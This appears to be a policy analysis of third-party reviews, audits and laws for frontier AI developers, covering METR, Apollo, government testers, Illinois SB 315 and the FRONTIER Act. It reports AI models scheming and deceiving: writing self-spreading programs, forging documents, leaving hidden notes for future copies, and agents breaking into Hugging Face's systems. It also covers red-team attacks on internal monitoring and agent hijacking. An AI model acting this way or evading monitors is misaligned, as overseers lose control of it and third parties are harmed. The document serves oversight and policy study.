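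For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas its October announcement limited redactions to narrow categories. The work started two months before that announcement, which may explain the difference. Anthropic has a serious reason to redact, because a public guide to faster AI research would help the least careful developer as much as anyone. But when experts disagree about what the evidence means, a second group of experts ought to see it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

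METR has also run brief tests of new models. It gave Opus 5.5 five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, but did not try to check whether Anthropic was keeping to any threshold in its policies or assess the model's alignment. In September it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 with similar access, plus a questionnaire and an interview. METR (2026) found the model a substantial step beyond an earlier one, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that it could fully automate AI research. METR published that summary in November and referred readers to the longer assessment for its broader view. Outsiders with ordinary access can tell that a model has improved, but they need internal data to tell whether the company's research has sped up.

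The longer assessment did attract attention. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's finding with the chief executive's own appeals to slow down, but METR had no power to take further action on it.

### Four companies at once

Reviews of one developer cannot show whether its competitors are any better. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered the same month at each company. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside a company might deliberately do harm there. According to a copy of METR's announcement in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and read the models' reasoning.

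METR organised its findings by means, motive and opportunity. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge. METR did not report finding one under way. About four months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which was a different kind of event but made the warning look less theoretical.

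METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the shared report. METR says the shared report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. The private reports may have prompted fixes that outsiders will never hear about. Keeping them private also makes it hard to tell which company had the worst problems, which a customer would want to know.

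The clearest practical results have come from attacks on the companies' own defences. In March, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company then patched (METR, 2026). None of the weaknesses severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report. In October, METR published a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises turned up faults that the company's staff had missed, so the other developers probably have some as well.

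### Apollo, government testers and a test between rivals

Of the outside reviewers, Apollo Research has come closest to telling a developer not to release a model. In spring 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found that the model schemed and deceived at unusually high rates. It tried to write self-spreading programs, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, although these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version inside or outside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the report released with the finished model in May, and said it had largely fixed the problem by then.

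Anthropic didn't release the version Apollo objected to, but this is only weak evidence that the test worked, because the company was still training the model and would have replaced that early version anyway. Some of the faults also came from a mistake in the training data that Anthropic's own staff identified.

Government testing has led to some of the best-documented fixes. In September 2025, OpenAI disclosed that the US government's AI centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The testers combined these flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents and could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK AI Security Institute had also sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways round its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to fixes.

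OpenAI itself reported these successes and had an interest in appearing responsive, but the flaws were specific and the testers could have contradicted its account. Such tests happen only if the developer agrees, and Anthropic reportedly declined to submit a model to the British institute in 2026.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025. Each company switched off some of its outer safeguards for the other, and they published their results together in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was at least as well aligned as its own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help a simulated user with dangerous requests, such as planning attacks. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more but made more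 mistakes.

A competitor has the skill and the incentive to find faults, but also a reason to soften its criticism, since its own models will be reviewed next. Both companies used tests they had developed in-house, which may suit the models they were developed on. OpenAI said that GPT-5, released after the tests, improved on several of the weaknesses, including excessive flattery of users and weak resistance to misuse. OpenAI was already working on these problems, so the exercise may have contributed little to the improvement.

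### Grades from public information

Reviewers can assess what a company publishes without its permission, and Brundage and colleagues found that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

The best-known of these assessments is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, but outside experts do the grading, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The July edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including present harms and information sharing. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). The table compares the July grades with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

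| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | F |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F |
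| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

Existential safety covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. No company, including the two that talk most about the danger, scored above a D+ in this category.

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI lost a letter grade over 0.03 points, and the July edition had two more indicators than the previous one. The drops of about half a point each at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss.

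Anthropic's overall grade held steady even though its grade for risk assessment fell from B to C+ and its grades for governance and safety frameworks rose slightly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the institute's broader finding that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments while their models grew more powerful.

The panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) includes Sharon Li, a computer scientist who studies reliable AI, and another academic who initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Other experts could reasonably disagree with the panel about how much each of the six areas matters. Specialists in employment discrimination, for example, might have ranked the companies differently.

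Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition of the Index did not take all of the company's safety work into account. Any assessment based mainly on public evidence must miss some of this work, and a developer that works carefully but publishes little will get a worse grade than it deserves. But a company can address this problem by publishing more or giving a reviewer internal access.

Studies of voluntary commitments are also limited to public evidence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On the promise to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

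A zero here means the researchers found no public evidence. Some of the 11 companies probably had decent security but didn't publish details that could help thieves. The score is still a fair criticism of the pledge, because nobody outside these companies could tell whether they were keeping it.

### What changed, and what is still missing

Outside reviews have led to a few well-documented changes. OpenAI fixed flaws that government testers found, Anthropic patched weaknesses in its monitoring, and METR's review led to revisions of a risk report. METR also reviewed how OpenAI planned to test gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download, and later published its recommendations along with how OpenAI responded. Most of these changes were to software, documents or test methods, and none of the reviews described here stopped a finished model from being released to the public.

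Broader claims for outside review have less evidence behind them. The Frontier Model Forum says outside review can build confidence in safety claims, and Anthropic hopes deep access will close the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own. Both seem plausible, but greater confidence is a benefit only if the safety claims are true. No one has measured whether reviewed developers cause less harm than they would without review.

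The public record may understate the successes of outside reviews. A tester who finds a dangerous flaw before release often can't describe it publicly, and the developer may fix it without telling anybody. The same secrecy can also hide advice that a company ignored.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR can restrain a developer at all, arguing that it has too few staff and too many friends in the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

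The 2026 reviews partly answer this. METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's arguments was inadequate and that a headline claim could have been more informative, criticisms that a captured reviewer would have been tempted to withhold. But Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic decided what METR could see and could redact what METR published, and METR could not require the company to act on any of its findings.

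Anthropic's own governance has not filled this gap. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not when Mowshowitz (2026) examined it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed two sections of the report.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1, the lowest of their assurance levels, as the peak of current practice. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and went deeper than that on one question, the company's research speed, using internal data and interviews that AAL-1 would not require. But its assessment left out most of what an audit of the whole developer would include, such as who could steal its models or override its safety staff. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access,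 according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Repeatability may be the hardest to achieve, because a second team would need the same confidential information to check the first team's work.

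## Legal duties, voluntary pledges and what follows from a finding

METR needed Anthropic's permission to investigate and could not make the company act on its findings. A law can require developers to accept outside audits. Illinois passed the first US law that does this for frontier developers, and its details matter because a reluctant developer will do only what the law requires.

### The Illinois audit law, step by step

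The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), or on 7 July according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but under the final text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the two main duties, to publish a safety framework and to hire an auditor, start only in 2028. The law firm Cooley wrongly gives 1 January 2028 as the date the law takes effect.

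#### Who must hire an auditor

The Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about serious incidents. Only "large frontier developers" need an audit, meaning companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company that passes that threshold later has 90 days before the duty begins.

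The Act covers only catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or by escaping control. A chatbot that encouraged 60 suicides over a year would probably fall outside this definition, because each death would be a separate incident. Illinois has therefore sided with those who want frontier audits to concentrate on catastrophes.

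The law covers models that a company never releases. A developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of its assessments of this risk, normally every three months. A law that applied only to products would not have covered the research prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in.

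#### Who may do the audit

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so the state may have to decide whether the term includes a business partnership like the one between Anthropic and Accenture, or the free model use that METR accepts from developers.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for company accounts but hardly exist for frontier AI. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify at first. Accountants may not know enough about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the required independence.

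A developer may also change auditors every year, as X did under the EU's Digital Services Act. But in Illinois, a new auditor can demand the unredacted version of anything the developer has published under the state's Act, including the previous audit report. A developer therefore can't easily hide an old finding from a new auditor, whereas researchers who resubmit a rejected machine-learning paper can easily hide the earlier reviews from new reviewers.

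#### What the auditor can see

Auditors can have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work. The developer may require them to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions protect secrets, but an auditor subject to all of them would have to write a detailed report from memory.

The Act mentions materials but gives no explicit right to interview staff or test systems. An auditor could argue that the list of materials is open-ended, or refuse to sign a report without interviews. A developer could reply that documents are enough, but METR's work at Anthropic suggests they are not, since METR found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that no document described.

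#### The report and the redactions

The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommends improvements. The report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. This assessment could be the most useful part of the report, because it gives an outsider a reason to ask how often safety staff requested a delay and whether they got it. The auditor must list the people involved and their conflicts of interest, explain the method, and sign the report.

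Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

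The state's attorney general and emergency agency also get only the redacted version, even if they ask for the report. The Act exempts any unredacted copies they hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. But nobody outside the company routinely checks whether the redactions are justified. An auditor could at least state in the report whether it agrees with the redactions, as METR has done.

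The 30 days start when the developer receives the report, and the Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish it. So a developer could hire an auditor in January 2028 and publish nothing until 2029.

#### The penalties

Only the attorney general can seek the Act's main fines, though the emergency agency can impose smaller ones over the yearly disclosure statement that large developers must file. A developer can be fined for skipping the audit, failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, making false statements or breaking its own framework. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company that needs an audit, the maximum first fine is

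$1 million / $500 million = 0.2%

of a year's revenue. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, it is 0.005%. The Digital Services Act's ceiling of 6% of turnover would be $30 million even for the smallest of these companies.

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four assurance levels costs $1 million or more, so skipping the first audit might cost no more than having it. A developer that skipped several could expect rising fines and bad publicity. If a court counted each breach of a framework separately, five breaches could cost $13 million ($1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other four), which is still a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

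### Compliance is not safety

Under the Illinois Act, an auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section, which requires the developer to write, publish and follow a framework on certain subjects. The section doesn't set a maximum level of risk, name any test a model must pass, or require the auditor to test a model.

Suppose a developer's framework treats a model as dangerous only if it can create a new virus without any human help. The developer tests a model that can guide a competent biologist through most of the work, correctly finds that it falls below the threshold, and releases it. An auditor could truthfully report full compliance. The auditor might also criticise the threshold, but the Act doesn't require an opinion on it.

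The Act limits the audit to compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and the audit itself, although Cooley describes it as covering compliance with the whole Act. The rules on incident reports and whistleblowers are in other sections. Because the framework must describe how the company responds to serious incidents, an auditor will look at some of the company's incident handling, but need not check whether it reported every incident to the state on time.

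The law also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises to test each model for four weeks can be fined if it stops after three, while one that promises "appropriate testing" is hard to fault. A company that materially weakens a promise must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which lets journalists and competitors see the change but gives nobody the power to veto it.

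A compliance audit still has value. The serious failures at OpenAI in 2026 included monitors that didn't cover some tests and a shutdown that failed. If a developer promises in its framework to monitor all such tests, a competent auditor with access to the records can find out whether it does.

#### Which incidents reach the state

The state will learn about few failures from incident reports. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts as critical only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if a catastrophic risk has materialised. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

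The Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met this definition unless the agents' conduct fell into the last category. Even then, OpenAI could have disputed how much the risk had increased. An auditor who reads the internal incident files may therefore learn far more than the state does.

Staff are another source of information. The Act bans retaliation against employees responsible for managing the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation. Large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for complaints and monthly updates on each one. Officers and directors see the complaints at least quarterly, except those about themselves. This is better than OpenAI's own framework, which leaves unclear who would investigate a complaint about the chief executive. But this section may not protect an engineer who works only on making models more capable.

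### California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as Illinois's law. Both require large developers to publish a framework, and neither requires an audit. The table compares them with Illinois's law and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside audit or evaluation | Maximum penalty |
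|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No audit; the framework must explain how the developer uses third parties | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No audit; the framework must explain how the developer uses third parties | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Yearly compliance audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
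| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary | Outside evaluators for some models, with exceptions; no yearly compliance audit | None for declining to sign; the AI Act itself allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind California's SB 53. AI changes so quickly that rules written early may be bad, but waiting may leave people unprotected. The law is therefore meant to produce evidence for better rules later. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies verify their claims.

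Verification is the weaker half so far. California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. California also has no yearly audit report to check a company's statements against. Singer and colleagues accept that the state still needs a stronger system of evaluators and better information about serious incidents, and that it must prepare for AI that automates AI research. Illinois could supply some of the missing evidence, because its audit reports will be public and will mostly cover the same companies.

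The EU can impose larger penalties than Illinois, although its Code is voluntary. A company may refuse to sign the Code, as Meta did, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. A fine of 3% of revenue would be $600 million for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. The Code allows a company's own staff to check its risk management, which is closer to internal audit than to what Illinois requires.

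### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have outsiders judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which Illinois doesn't require. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two tiers for the bigger developers. A "large" developer has had revenue above $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need a yearly audit of compliance with its own framework. The wording of this requirement is close to that of Illinois, but the bill would give the auditor access to personnel and systems as well as documents, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive an unredacted copy of the audit.

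A developer counts as "very large" if it has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

#### What counts as adequate

Under the bill, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One simple way to apply this is

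expected benefit > chance of catastrophe × damage from catastrophe

In a hypothetical case, a model is expected to bring $5 billion of benefits, and a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, the expected damage is $100 million and the model passes. If the chance is one in 100, the expected damage is $10 billion and it fails. No current safety test can reliably distinguish these two probabilities. The standard also lets a very profitable model impose more risk than a less useful one, even if the people at risk get none of the benefit. Still, it rightly requires the verifier to weigh a model's expected damage against its benefits.

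#### From the verifier's report to an emergency order

At least every six months, the IVO would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not negotiate over the text first. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would carry out the recommended corrections, and the IVO would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. The developer would send its response, with that opinion, to the Under Secretary within 30 days of receiving the report.

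If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. This rule resembles the expiring conclusions that Brundage and colleagues want. Officials could also order an extra assessment after an incident or a major change to a model.

If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the Secretary's powers. A provisional order could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and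 doing so wilfully would be a crime.

These would be the strongest consequences of a bad finding in any of the laws and bills described here, but they apply only to emergencies. For lesser problems, the bill would fine developers that don't answer the IVO or that misrepresent what they have done. It leaves the Under Secretary to write rules on when developers must make corrections. Without such rules, a developer could reply on time that it disagrees. In an emergency, the Secretary, a political appointee, would make the final decision and could ignore the IVO's warning.

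#### Incentives for the verifier

An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction. This exception is a good incentive because it protects a verifier that reports problems.

The bill then weakens it by protecting IVOs from lawsuits after a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. Without this protection, a small organisation might refuse the work because it could not insure itself against $1 billion in damages. But an IVO that was merely careless could lose only its licence, and only after the harm had occurred.

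Another weakness is that the Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with half the computing power, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

#### Backers, critics and progress

OpenAI supports parts of the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It was the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. The gaps in the Hugging Face transcripts support Germer's point about records. The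 bill requires IVOs and developers to keep the materials that support an assessment for five years, but this helps only if somebody recorded the events.

The Hugging Face break-in also prompted a proposed change to the FRONTIER Act. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September. The bill's definition of a critical incident is already wider than Illinois's, because it covers any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anybody is hurt. The House has been slow with AI bills in general. Eleven had cleared committee by 17 September, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

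The bill would also override the state laws. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in auditing, verification, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk, and the summary from Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, developers might never have to undergo an Illinois audit. They would face a stricter federal system instead, unless Congress weakened the audit provisions but kept the ban on state rules.

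To avoid duplication, Illinois's emergency agency can designate a federal law as equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the federal law then satisfies the state law too. The federal law must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

### Voluntary pledges and how they can become binding

Six signatories, including OpenAI, joined a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord does not specify the standards auditors should use, the deadline for completing audits or the penalty for breaking the pledge. A company could keep such a pledge even if it hired an auditor to apply an easy standard and allowed the work to drag on. Voluntary pledges can also be hard to check, as the 2023 White House commitments were.

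Pledges have advantages over legal duties. Companies can sign one in weeks, while Illinois allowed 18 months between passing its law and requiring an audit. A pledge can also cover companies in states with no audit law and give evaluators practice before a legal duty begins.

The state laws could make some pledges enforceable. Illinois prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If a company announced that outside auditors had full access and then secretly restricted them, the attorney general could seek a fine, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer wrote its pledge into its framework, breaking the pledge would also be illegal.

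This could give an auditor power over a release. If a company promised in its framework not to sell any model until it had fixed every serious audit finding, Illinois could fine it for releasing one early. The fine would be small, and the company could delete the promise, but it would have to justify the deletion in public.

### How a finding changes a decision

Publicity is the only consequence every Illinois audit will have. A verdict such as "substantially complied, with two material deviations" is harder to compare across companies than the error rates in *Gender Shades*, especially if the developer has redacted both deviations. Publicity would work better if auditors described problems in a common format and reported each year which earlier problems the developer had fixed.

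Fines matter only if they exceed the cost of a correction. Take the earlier example of a defect that costs $2 million to fix. In Illinois, a maximum first fine of $1 million wouldn't justify the repair even if exposure and punishment were certain. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If a violation lasted 100 days and the developer had a 5% chance of paying the maximum, the expected fine would be

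0.05 × 100 × $1 million = $5 million

and the repair would be worth making. Most of this difference comes from counting days, which also rewards a developer for fixing the problem quickly.

Lawsuits could cost much more. The Illinois Act gives victims no new right to sue, but they keep their rights under other laws. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in litigation and that reports may serve as "roadmaps for regulators". If a company faces a $200 million claim and an ignored audit finding raises its chance of losing from 20% to 60%, the finding adds $80 million to the expected cost of not fixing the defect.

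The same threat makes developers want less informative audits. Cooley advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers confidential. A developer might discuss its worst problems only through lawyers and leave them out of the files it gives the auditor. Auditors should therefore report when a company has withheld something as privileged, even if they can't report what it was.

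Insurers can act before anybody is harmed. If an audit finding raised a $10 million premium by 30%, the developer would pay an extra $3 million a year, three times Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, until it fixed the fault. The insurer would also have a financial reason to check the repair. But Illinois doesn't require developers to have insurance. Insurers know little about how often AI causes catastrophes and will limit how much they pay, so the largest losses would still fall on other people.

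Procurement gives customers a similar power. A hospital or government department could refuse to renew a contract until the developer had fixed the problem identified in a finding. The FRONTIER Act would preserve the states' rules for their own purchases, so a state that could no longer require audits by law might still demand them from its suppliers. Pressure from customers would affect a developer's decisions only if the customer was large enough or others followed. It would also do little about dangerous internal models unless the contract's terms applied to the whole company.

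The most direct consequence of an audit finding would be to stop a release, but nothing in the Illinois Act lets the state block a model on that basis. Illinois does bar large developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, but this statement lists addresses, owners and contacts, and failing to file it carries a penalty of $1,000 a day. Audits take place yearly, so a report may arrive after several new models are already on sale. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would give officials some power to intervene, but only when catastrophe is imminent, so they are unlikely to change many ordinary release decisions.

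### Whether audit duties protect large companies

An audit takes up a larger share of a small company's income than a large company's, so critics can object that audit laws protect dominant companies, which also have lawyers and compliance staff and may help write the standards. OpenAI's support for federal audits is consistent with this suspicion, but equally consistent with wanting one national rule or safer competitors.

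The revenue threshold answers much of the objection. A start-up with $20 million in revenue would not need an audit. For a company with $500 million in revenue, an AAL-1 audit at the estimated $300,000 to $600,000 would cost 0.06% to 0.12% of revenue. Even a $1 million audit would cost 0.2%, much less than such a company is likely to spend on computing.

The FRONTIER Act goes further by making duties grow with the developer's size. Its sponsors want this scaling and a single national standard in place of different state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the lead sponsor says the bill concentrates oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. Only companies with revenue above $5 billion over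 three years would need continuing verification, so the heaviest costs would fall on the companies that critics say the law protects.

The shortage of auditors could hurt smaller companies more than the audit fee. A company that has just passed $500 million in revenue has 90 days to hire an auditor. By then its larger competitors may have hired most of the qualified people on long contracts, and some evaluators may refuse a new client because they can't staff the work. Regulators could help smaller companies by allowing more time when no qualified auditor is available, or by paying to train more auditors.

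The thresholds also leave out some companies that may be dangerous. A new laboratory could raise $10 billion, train a model as capable as any other and sell nothing. It would have to report serious incidents, but neither Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act would require it to have an audit, because their audit requirements depend on revenue. A rule based on spending alone would cover such companies without burdening small firms, since a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.
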